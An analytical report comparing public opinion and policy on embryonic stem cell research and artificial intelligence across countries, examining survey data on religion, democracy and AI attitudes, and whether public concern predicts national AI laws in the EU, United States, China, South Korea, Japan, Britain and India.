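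Approval of stem cell research was 73% in the United States, 81% in Canada and 62% in Europe, counting people who wanted tighter regulation as approving. Most of the gap between Europe and the United States came from the 15% of Europeans who answered "don't know". Among Europeans who gave an opinion, about 73% approved. The American figure fits Jasanoff's point that Bush's limits went against majority opinion.

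Religion did predict what individuals thought, especially in North America. The table shows the percentage who approved, by how often they attended religious services.

| Attendance | United States | Canada | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a week | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Once a week | 63% | 70% | 46% |
| About once a month | 77% | 81% | 56% |
| Twice a year or less | 87% | 86% | 64% |

The most frequent attenders of religious services were about equally supportive everywhere. North America stood out for its very high approval among people who rarely attended. On a four-point scale of approval, each step up in attendance lowered the average by about 0.19 points in the United States and 0.11 in Europe. But region and attendance together explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Adding age, sex, education and people's views on the research's morality and benefits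 raised that to 36%.

Moral judgements also mattered more to Americans' overall view than to Europeans'. In the full model, a one-point rise in moral acceptability went with a rise in approval of about 0.30 points in the United States and 0.13 in Europe. For perceived benefit, the rise was about 0.28 points in the United States and 0.59 in Europe. Europeans' approval therefore depended mostly on expected benefits, while Americans gave the two roughly equal weight.

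The transatlantic comparison has some weaknesses. The North American interviewers described breakthroughs in understanding diabetes and Parkinson's disease before asking for an opinion, which may have raised approval. The moral question was also worded differently in Europe, and this could explain part of the difference in its effect. Allum and colleagues checked each European country separately and found none that resembled the United States or Canada. This makes it less likely that a few unusual countries produced the European result, but it doesn't solve the problem with the questions, because they were the same across Europe.

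The survey suggests how a minority could influence policy. Religious Americans differed more clearly from their secular neighbours than religious Europeans did from theirs, and the Republican Party already represented many of them on abortion. The opposition's intensity and organisation probably mattered more than its size.

### Jewish and Islamic views of the early embryo

Catholic doctrine gives an embryo a right to life from fertilisation, wherever it is, but in Jewish law its status depends heavily on whether it is in the womb. The Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *The Use of Embryonic Stem Cells for Therapeutic Research* (2001) explains that a fetus gains status gradually and becomes fully equal to its mother only at birth. The Talmud describes an embryo in its first 40 days as "mere water", though some authorities give it considerable protection once it is in the womb. An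 embryo in a laboratory has a lower status because it is very unlikely to become a child. For example, people may break the Sabbath to save an implanted embryo but not one in a dish.

The academy's report treats destroying a laboratory embryo that could still be implanted as similar to wasting semen, which Jewish law forbids. The duty to save lives can override this prohibition, so scientists may create embryos, including by cloning, for research that will probably save people. They may also use embryos that can no longer be implanted. The report warns against banning useful research merely because it might lead to more abortions or to the cloning of babies.

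Many Muslim scholars also distinguish between early and later embryos. They commonly place ensoulment, when an embryo receives a soul, at 120 days after conception, based on a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that describes three stages of 40 days each. Others place it at about 40 days. Both dates come long after scientists take stem cells, and helping the sick is a religious duty, so many scholars allow research on leftover embryos. Some still object because they believe an embryo without a soul may deserve respect as a potential person.

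Iran shows that a religious government can support embryonic stem cell research. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, endorsed the research in 2002, and scientists at the Royan Institute in Tehran announced an embryonic stem cell line the following year. Iran's leaders also wanted scientific prestige and some independence from foreign medicine. Islamic doctrine made the research easier to approve, but it can't explain why Iran invested so much more in stem cells than many other Muslim countries with similar teachings.

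In Israel, too, religion and scientific ambition both favored embryonic stem cell research. An Israeli doctor, Joseph Itskovitz-Eldor, helped isolate the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, so the country had expertise to protect before the academy wrote its report. *Law and bioethics in Israel* warns against assuming that religious influence on Israeli medical law has always been restrictive, and uses stem cell research as one of its examples.

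But Israel's rules do not come only from Jewish law. hPSCreg, a registry of stem cell lines, describes the country as permissive with restrictions and notes that Israeli research guidelines address the 14-day rule. Jewish law does not recognise that limit, and the academy's report calls it arbitrary. Israeli scientists had practical reasons to follow a standard that foreign colleagues and journals accepted.

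### Singapore and China

Singapore's government launched a plan to build a biomedical industry in June 2000, before it had settled the ethics of embryo research. It appointed a Bioethics Advisory Committee that December. The committee consulted religious groups, and in 2002 it recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old. A 2004 law banned the cloning of babies and set the same 14-day limit. The government also built a large research campus, Biopolis, and recruited scientists from abroad.

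No single religion could account for this policy, because Singapore has large Buddhist, Christian, Muslim, Taoist and Hindu communities. Catholic representatives opposed destroying embryos, while the country's Islamic council accepted research within the 14-day limit. The government could therefore find religious support for a permissive policy, but it had already committed money to the industry. Economic ambition explains the policy at least as much as religious doctrine does, and probably more.

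In 2003, China's science and health ministries issued guidelines that allowed research on leftover and cloned embryos for up to 14 days but banned the cloning of babies. Some writers explain China's position through Confucian thought, in which a person's moral life begins at birth. Buddhism, which has many followers in China, is harder to reconcile with the research, because its first precept forbids killing and many Buddhists believe that life begins at conception.

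The Confucian explanation is hard to test. China's government wanted to catch up with Western biotechnology, and its one-child policy gave it no reason to promote legal protection for embryos. Opponents also had no free elections or independent churches they could use to force a debate. The lack of visible opposition could mean that few people objected, or that those who did could not affect the law.

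### Reprogrammed cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. In 2007 his team and one in Wisconsin got the same result with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) can become almost any tissue in the body, and making them doesn't destroy an embryo. They can also match a patient's DNA. Scientists had hoped to get matching cells by cloning embryos, but the Korean team that claimed to have done so had faked its results.

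The discovery let opponents of embryo research support a search for cures without giving up their moral position. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* notes that some people expected the debate to disappear. It became less intense, but nobody had answered the question of what people owe to an embryo, though some experiments could now avoid it.

Other experiments still needed embryonic cells. Scientists used them as a standard for judging whether iPS cells behaved properly, and by 2025 companies were testing treatments made from embryonic cells for diabetes and Parkinson's disease in late-stage trials. iPS cells also could not replace embryos in research on how embryos develop, or help a German patient who needed a treatment made from embryonic cells. Taupitz pointed out in 2010 that the Stem Cell Act allowed imports only for research, not for ordinary medical care.

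The alternative cells later became an argument for cutting support for embryonic ones. After reports in September 2025 that NIH would not continue 17 grants for research on fetal tissue, *NIH fetal tissue research ban unfolding; hESC work next?* (2025) predicted that embryonic stem cell funding might also be cut. On 22 January 2026 NIH stopped funding research that used fetal tissue from elective abortions. The next day it stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines for federally funded work while it reviewed whether scientists still needed them.

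NIH (2026) let researchers keep using the 503 lines it had already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. The pause therefore works much like Bush's cut-off date, though the official reasons were scientific and administrative. NIH had last approved a line in December 2023, its funding for embryonic stem cell research had levelled off since 2019, and its funding for iPS research was rising. These figures show that demand for new lines had fallen, but not that researchers no longer needed any. Receiving few applications is also a weak reason to stop reviewing them.

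ISSCR, the international society of stem cell researchers, asked NIH to lift the pause and called embryonic cells irreplaceable. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reported its argument that new limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since federal money already could not pay for the destruction. That claim is slightly overstated, because grants for using new lines can encourage private laboratories to make them. But so few new lines were reaching NIH that the effect was probably small. *Public Comment* (2026), from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, urged NIH to end its funding altogether. NIH still listed the pause in August 2026.

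iPS cells have also brought the original question back in a new form, because scientists can use them to build models of embryos. The Dickey-Wicker amendment defines an embryo broadly enough to include an organism made from ordinary body cells. NIH has funded some flat cultures that imitate part of early development, but it has decided that it may not support some models that more closely resemble a whole embryo.

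## What people in different countries think of AI, and whether religion matters

People in the most religious countries are no more hostile to AI than people elsewhere, and on one broad measure they are more favourable. Within a single country, though, religious people are sometimes warier of AI than less religious people. A forecaster who assumes that this pattern also holds between countries could predict the opposite of a country's actual opinion.

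### Where people are hopeful and where they are nervous

Commentators usually describe Asia and Latin America as hopeful about AI, and Europe and North America as nervous. The 32-country survey in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) supports this. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to feel excited about products and services that use it. Many respondents said AI made them both excited and nervous.

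Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people to weigh one feeling against the other. Their survey for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. The table gives the results for eleven countries. The last column shows the share of people who chose none of the three answers.

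| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
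| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

These figures only partly match the usual description. South Koreans and Indians were the least concerned, and Americans and Italians the most. But Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, and concern in Argentina (39%) and Mexico (35%) was also above the 25-country median of 34%. A larger share of Swedes than of Indonesians were mainly excited.

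Sampling may explain some of the disagreement over Latin America. Ipsos recruits mostly online, whereas Pew interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and could reach those with little internet access. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, so an online sample probably overstates enthusiasm.

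Low concern can also mean that people don't know much about AI. A quarter of Indians gave Pew no answer, and in India and Kenya fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. Across the 25 countries, the share who had heard a lot about it correlated strongly with national income (0.81). Opinion in the poorer countries may therefore change a good deal as people encounter AI.

The largest of these surveys covers 47 countries and 48,340 people. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output, compared with 39% in advanced economies. They also report that four in five people in emerging economies regularly use AI on purpose. India was among the countries with the highest use, yet Pew found a few months later that most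 Indians had barely heard of AI. The 47-country survey used online panels, so its Indian respondents probably had much better internet access than the average Indian.

Even in these panels, countries differed more in optimism than in worry. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), puts optimism at 82% in emerging economies and 61% in advanced ones, and worry at 56% and 64%. People in countries with more optimism may still want protection from the same dangers as people in countries where more people are worried.

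Support for regulating AI varies less between countries than trust in AI does. About 70% of respondents in the 47 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, including a majority in almost every country. Countries differ much more in whether people trust their own government to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to do so, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. The gap between the most and least trusting countries was 67 percentage points, about twice the gap in concern about AI.

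People's opinions of foreign regulators seem to have even less to do with AI. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 57% of Turks who viewed the United States favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who viewed it unfavourably. The answers about regulation mostly follow what people think of America, but someone who saw only those answers might take them for a judgement on AI policy.

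Enough people are now concerned about AI for it to matter politically. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third listed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ranking it above immigration and energy security. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were mainly concerned about AI in June 2026, barely changed from 50% a year earlier.

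### Democracy as a rival explanation

In more democratic countries, people tend to accept AI less, consider it less trustworthy and say they would trust it less. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found this in *Democracy and AI Acceptance* by comparing the results of the 47-country survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10.

Much of this link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, national income and people's familiarity with AI. The remaining link was modest. An index score five points higher, roughly the difference between a partly authoritarian system and a full democracy, was associated with scores 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales from 1 to 7. For trust in AI, the remaining link was too weak to distinguish from zero.

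Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to unexplained official decisions may be less bothered by unexplained decisions by machines. People brought up to defer to authority may also accept a technology the authorities promote. Or some respondents may think it unwise to criticise such a technology in a survey. The pattern held when the researchers excluded China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so it isn't due to just a few enthusiastic autocracies.

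The study added a measure of how individualistic each country is to try to rule out culture as an explanation, and this made little difference to the results for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness. The test is limited because the measure did not cover all 47 countries and individualism is only one aspect of culture. Political culture is also one of the five components of the Democracy Index, so the index and culture are partly overlapping explanations.

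Still, democracy explains some of the differences that people attribute to regional values. Adding the democracy index to the analysis cut the gap in attitudes between emerging and advanced economies by 35–40%. A country's level of democracy is a more useful guide to its attitudes than its location in Asia, a category that includes countries as different as India and Japan.

### The World Values Survey

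The best evidence on religion comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running project that asks people in many countries about family, faith, politics and science. In *Conditional Values*, Sam Flanders and Melati Nungsari analysed provisional data from its eighth wave, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries. Fieldwork began in 2024 in 16 countries and in 2025 in the other eight.

The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. This is broader than asking whether AI makes someone nervous, since a person can fear for their own job and still expect AI to cure diseases. Of those who gave a view, 57.4% were favourable. A further 4,730 people said they had not heard of AI, and about 2,000 said they didn't know.

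Flanders and Nungsari grouped the countries by their people's values, leaving out opinions on AI. Including those opinions would have made the groups differ on AI simply because of the sorting method.

| Group | Countries | Favourable, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |
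| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% |

A simple prediction that more religious countries would view AI less favourably would have ranked the first group last. The opposite prediction also fails, because the mixed group, which includes devout countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan, was less favourable than the secular group. Four countries are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about religious countries in general.

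The religious-traditional group leads only if people who had never heard of AI are excluded, and it had more of them than the other groups. Including them lowers the favourable share to roughly 54% in the religious-traditional group, 50% in the mixed group and 57% in the secular group, which puts the secular group first. People who haven't heard of AI are not opponents of it, however, and the religious-traditional countries don't appear hostile to AI on either measure.

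The researchers also sorted individuals into eleven profiles by their values and social position, again leaving out their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among secular individualists. But it was also above 60% in three other religious profiles, and only 54.1% in the most secular and cosmopolitan profile.

Differences between the profiles accounted for just 0.70% of the variation in individual opinion. Someone who guessed that every respondent had a favourable view would be right about 57% of the time. Knowing each respondent's profile would change the guess only for the profile in which 49.1% were favourable, and would raise the success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

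Values may still matter, because sorting people into eleven groups discards most of what the survey recorded about them. A statistical model that used their separate answers was much better at predicting their views of AI. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Optimism about science and technology was the clearest predictor of views of AI overall. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries, though not in every run of the model. In the secular group, an increase of one standard deviation in optimism about science was associated with a rise of 14.3 percentage points in favourable views of AI, compared with 8.0 points in the mixed group. The religious-traditional group showed no clear link, and people there were favourable to AI despite being less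 optimistic about science in general.

Flanders and Nungsari then tested whether a model could predict opinion in a country it had not been trained on. On average, it correctly picked which of two people was more favourable to AI 65% of the time. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was right less than 55% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. This is a serious problem for applying a theory of AI attitudes across countries as different as Sweden and Egypt.

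The analysis is exploratory, the data are provisional, and nobody has confirmed that the question means the same thing in every language. The exact profiles changed when the researchers altered their method, but the link between profiles and AI opinion stayed weak. When they rebuilt the profiles from equal-sized national samples, the share of variation in AI opinion that the profiles explained rose only to about 1%.

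### Religious people and religious countries

Studies of individuals find some connection between religion and unease about AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that, in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, people who were more religious were more anxious about AI. In a second sample, of 411 religious Americans, those who were more religious were more likely to see AI as a threat.

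The American study also included questions about three possible reasons: views on social and moral change, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and an aversion to playing God. The results suggest that religious people's social identity and their dislike of interference with nature may be part of the explanation. This is plausible, since a machine that talks and reasons might seem to intrude on what makes humans special. But a survey taken at one time can't show that religion caused the aversion, which then caused the fear.

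Everyone in the American sample was religious, so the study compares the very devout with the less devout and cannot show how either group differs from atheists. Other research suggests the link is usually small. Flanders and Nungsari cite a study by Ronald Rice and Ming-Yi Wu of 32,330 people in 20 economies. In that study, religiosity was one of several factors connected with opinions on AI, and most of the effects were small.

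A link between religion and opinion of AI within countries may not hold when countries are compared. Suppose 80% of people in Country A are religious, and 64% of them think AI is good, compared with 72% of the non-religious. In Country B, only 30% are religious, and 54% of them think AI is good, compared with 64% of the non-religious. Religious people are less favourable in both countries, yet Country A, the more religious one, is more favourable overall, by 66% to 61%. Something else, such as hope of economic growth, has raised everyone's opinion of AI in Country A.

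The numbers are invented, but a similar pattern appears in the World Values Survey. Within the secular group of countries, which includes the United States, people less attached to religious authority and inherited obligations tended to be more favourable to AI. Yet the religious-traditional countries were more favourable as a group. Within those countries, more secular people seemed to be less favourable to AI, though the difference in this link between the two groups of countries narrowly missed statistical significance.

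The questions differ too. *God or the Machine?* measured anxiety and a sense of threat, while the World Values Survey's question was about the good of humanity. A devout Indonesian could reasonably fear AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

### Does Japan love robots?

According to a popular theory, Japan's religions make its people comfortable with intelligent machines. Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, recognises spirits in natural things and sometimes in objects, so the line between the living and the lifeless is less sharp than in Christianity. Some Japanese Buddhists hold a similar view. In the 1970s the roboticist Masahiro Mori argued that a robot could have the nature of a Buddha, and a Buddhist temple has held funerals for robot dogs.

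*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* gives a secular version of the argument. It attributes a positive Japanese view of AI to robots in everyday life and to a culture that values harmony and collaboration with machines, particularly in caring for old people. The article reviews earlier writing and contains no survey of its own.

Surveys give little support to the theory that Shinto makes the Japanese more favorable to AI. In Pew's study, the Japanese were somewhat less concerned about AI than people in the median country, but no more excited. Their answers were almost identical to those of Germans, while South Koreans were less concerned and more excited than the Japanese. Neither Germany nor South Korea has a Shinto tradition, and South Korea has a large Christian minority.

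Only 28% of Japanese respondents in the 47-country survey were willing to trust AI systems, the second-lowest share after Finland's 25%. Yet 53% of Japanese adults told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the low trust. Few people in Japan had any training in using AI, however, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people who trust AI tend to use it more.

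Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes toward robots in seven countries in a 2007 paper, and the Japanese participants were not especially enthusiastic. This counts against one possible defense of the theory, that the Japanese affection is for robots and so would not show up in the surveys about AI, most of which has no body. Japan does use a lot of industrial robots, but its shrinking workforce and some of the world's leading robot manufacturers would give it reason to automate regardless of what its people believed about spirits.

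### From the Moral Machine to killing without human control

For several years, the best-known evidence of cultural differences over AI came from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. Players saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

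The strength of these preferences varied. For example, players in a cluster of countries the researchers called "Eastern" cared less about saving the young. That cluster groups Japan and Taiwan with Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, so it hardly matches religious divisions.

The players were volunteers who found the game online, and they had no option to treat both groups equally. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that option, and most chose it, including when the choice was between young and old. The original experiment measured which lives people would favour if forced to choose, and its results were a poor guide to the rules they wanted for cars.

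In the same year Awad and colleagues published a study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, using older dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Countries differed in how many people approved of each sacrifice, but in every country fewer people approved of pushing a man to his death than of diverting a runaway trolley towards him.

In a more recent nine-country survey on military AI, Jungherr and colleagues measured opposition on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Respondents said how far they agreed that machines should never make such decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

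Agreement with these statements shows a moral objection, but it doesn't prove that the objection is absolutist. Someone might say "never" because they are sure machines will make terrible mistakes, but change their mind if an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do. To identify absolutists, researchers would have to describe such a weapon and ask again, much as surveys on GM food asked opponents whether any benefit could be large enough to justify it. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their questions to detect opposition that depends on results.

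*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found a common moral attitude behind people's judgements of four uses of AI. The same caution applies here, because a person can consider something a moral matter and still weigh its harms and benefits. Many people see lying as a moral matter, for instance, but will lie to protect a friend.

Even an absolute opponent of autonomous weapons may be easier to satisfy than an absolute opponent of destroying embryos. If the objection is that machines should not decide alone, a government can keep the weapon and require a human to approve each strike. Supervision would not satisfy someone who objects to destroying embryos.

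## Whether public attitudes predict national AI laws

Countries where people worry more about AI do not reliably have stricter AI laws. South Koreans are among the least worried people in the world about AI, yet their country has a general AI law with duties for the developers of very large models. The United States has no such federal law, though Americans are among the most worried. Public worry doesn't predict the strictness of other countries' laws much better.

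### Eight cases

The table compares public concern about AI with national AI laws as of December 2026. The attitude figures come from the Pew survey by Poushter and colleagues. A public counts as worried if its level of concern is above the survey's median of 34%.

| Jurisdiction | More concerned than excited | Binding general AI law in force? | Duties on frontier developers? | Fits the prediction? |
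|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 29% in Germany, 31% in Sweden, about half in Italy | Yes, though many duties start later | Yes | Unclear |
| United States, federal | 50% | No | No, only voluntary testing | No |
| United States, states | 50% nationally | Varies by state | In California now, in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Unclear |
| China | Not surveyed | No single law, but several binding regulations | Some, mainly about content | No |
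| South Korea | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | 28% | Yes, but without penalties | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 39% | No | No | No |
| India | 19% | No | No | Yes |

Pew did not survey China, but other surveys leave little doubt that the Chinese public is hopeful about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos mostly reaches urban internet users in China, so the figure for the whole country is probably lower.

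Two cases fit the prediction, four don't, and two are unclear. The unclear cases are the EU, where one law covers both Germans, who are relaxed about AI, and Italians, who are worried about it, and the American states, for which Pew has no separate figures. Even if both count as fits, the prediction is right in four cases out of eight, the same as the average result of random guessing.

Ranking the countries gives a worse result. Five have both a Pew figure and a national government that makes its own AI law: the United States, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea. South Korea's law is the strictest, Japan's comes next, and the other three have no AI law. One country therefore has a stricter law than the other in seven pairs, but the more worried country has the stricter law in only one of them, Japan and India.

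These cases are too few for a regression. With five countries, even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Testing attitudes against industry interests, legal tradition, state capacity and security competition would mean estimating six numbers (one for each explanation and a baseline) from eight rows, two of which share the same public. Adding all 27 EU members would give 27 measures of attitudes but still only one law, the AI Act. The table therefore can't show that attitudes have no effect, but it does show that someone who forecast these laws from public concern alone would have done badly.

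A different measure of opinion would change some of the results. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found strong support for regulation in China, so by that measure Chinese opinion would match the country's laws, but opinion in Britain and the United States would still not match British law or US federal law. A forecaster would also have to choose a measure before knowing which one predicts the laws.

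### Worried Americans and a permissive federal government

American voters did not ask for permissive federal AI policy. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May, and 80% of them, including 77% of Republicans, said that AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%), so some might be content with self-regulation.

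President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, with the stated aim of American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order doesn't itself override any state law. Instead, it threatened conditions on federal funding and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force had filed no lawsuits when the law firm wrote.

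Trump used an executive order because Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such provision from a budget bill, and another was left out of the annual defence bill. Some Republican governors and Trump supporters saw the idea as a gift to AI companies. The White House also opposed a Republican state legislator's bill that The Next Web (2026) called modest. The bill covered only companies that use at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and capped penalties at $1 million.

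US federal oversight of frontier models is voluntary. In June 2026, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August, but CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September, technology executives signed an accord at the White House (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

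Industry interests and competition with China explain this policy much better than public opinion does. Public opinion didn't produce a stricter policy, but it may have helped prevent a looser one, since members of Congress had little to gain from cancelling popular state laws.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. If the Senate draft became law, the federal row of the table would change from a misfit to a fit.

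US states have meanwhile passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

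Public concern may have encouraged these laws, but it doesn't explain which states passed them. Democrats controlled all three legislatures, although the Fox News poll found a gap of only six points between Democratic and Republican voters on protecting the public. California passed its law even though many of the leading AI companies are based there, so industry influence alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The companies did have some influence. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after several of them objected, then signed SB 53 a year later.

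The table also understates how much American law constrains AI, because the United States relies heavily on lawsuits after harm occurs. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, a draft discussion paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum by Richardson (2026), cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books and a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had become dependent on a chatbot. A country with weaker courts might need a statute to get the same effect.

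### Strict rules without a worried public

The Chinese public was hopeful about AI before most of the country's AI rules existed. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Over the next two years the government introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The chatbots' output must also conform to "core socialist values".

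A government that controls what its citizens read has a reason to regulate chatbots, even if those citizens view them favorably. China could also act quickly because its internet regulator already supervised the companies involved. Security competition has kept the rules light in Washington. It may have done the same in China for frontier risks, since the Chinese rules mainly cover content and deal much less with models that could, for example, help someone build a weapon.

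South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce those models' risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the Act supports the industry, including data centres, training data and start-ups. South Korean legislators often use a "basic act" to promote and regulate a field at the same time, so passing one does not necessarily mean that legislators or the public were alarmed.

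Japan's 2025 law also promotes AI, and it includes a request that companies cooperate with the government but no penalty for those that don't. The gap between the two countries is therefore smaller than it looks in the table. Having a general AI law is a rather poor measure of strictness, because a government may pass one to encourage investment.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so European attitudes to chatbots can't have inspired it. The Commission modelled it on product safety law, in which a maker must show that a lift or a toy meets certain standards before selling it. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. France and Germany had promising AI companies to protect. Italy joined them although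 its public is among the most worried about AI in Europe.

The three governments did not get their way. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this group. But in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Public concern had not suddenly fallen before the delay, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and European leaders were worried about competitiveness.

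Britain has the opposite combination, with a nervous public and no AI law. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products excite only 29% of Britons and make 62% nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. Ministers also wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, which seem to have mattered more to them than the public's nervousness.

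### Different requirements for the same principles

Laws rated equally strict can still require quite different things. In a ProMarket comparison, Fritz and Giardini went through 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements by the OECD principle each one served. The rulebooks stressed different principles, with over 40% of the EU's requirements concerning accountability. They also differed in how they put a principle into practice and in the details of requirements that looked the same.

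China and the EU mean different things by non-discrimination. China requires chatbot providers to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and forbids companies from using recommendation algorithms to charge some customers more than others. The EU bans certain practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. It also requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias.

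Other differences have little to do with values. Fritz and Giardini note that countries differ on how soon a company must report an AI incident, what the report must contain and who should receive it. California and New York also set different deadlines, and differences in moral views are unlikely to be the reason.

The comparison describes an earlier stage of AI law, when South Korea had only proposals. It also counts requirements without considering how strict they are, so a duty to file a form can count as much as a ban.

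### Where moral judgements do become law

Several American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Legal personhood would let an AI system own property or sue, as a company can. No state had granted AI this status, so the bans took away no existing rights.

These laws are weaker evidence of moral feeling about AI than they appear. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. Legislators were responding partly to campaigners who wanted legal rights for rivers and lakes, and they added AI to the list. Still, all three states are conservative and fairly religious, and the idea that only humans and their companies should be persons is a moral one. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further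 and prevent AI systems from being spouses.

The rules on fake sexual images show more evidence of moral judgement. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to ban "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and AI-generated sexual images of children. The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so European lawmakers were willing to delay costly safety rules while banning something that most people find disgusting.

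The United States took a similar position despite its permissive federal policy on AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. South Korea made it a crime in 2024 even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. Public concern about AI differs greatly between these countries, but their governments reached much the same judgement about sexual deepfakes.

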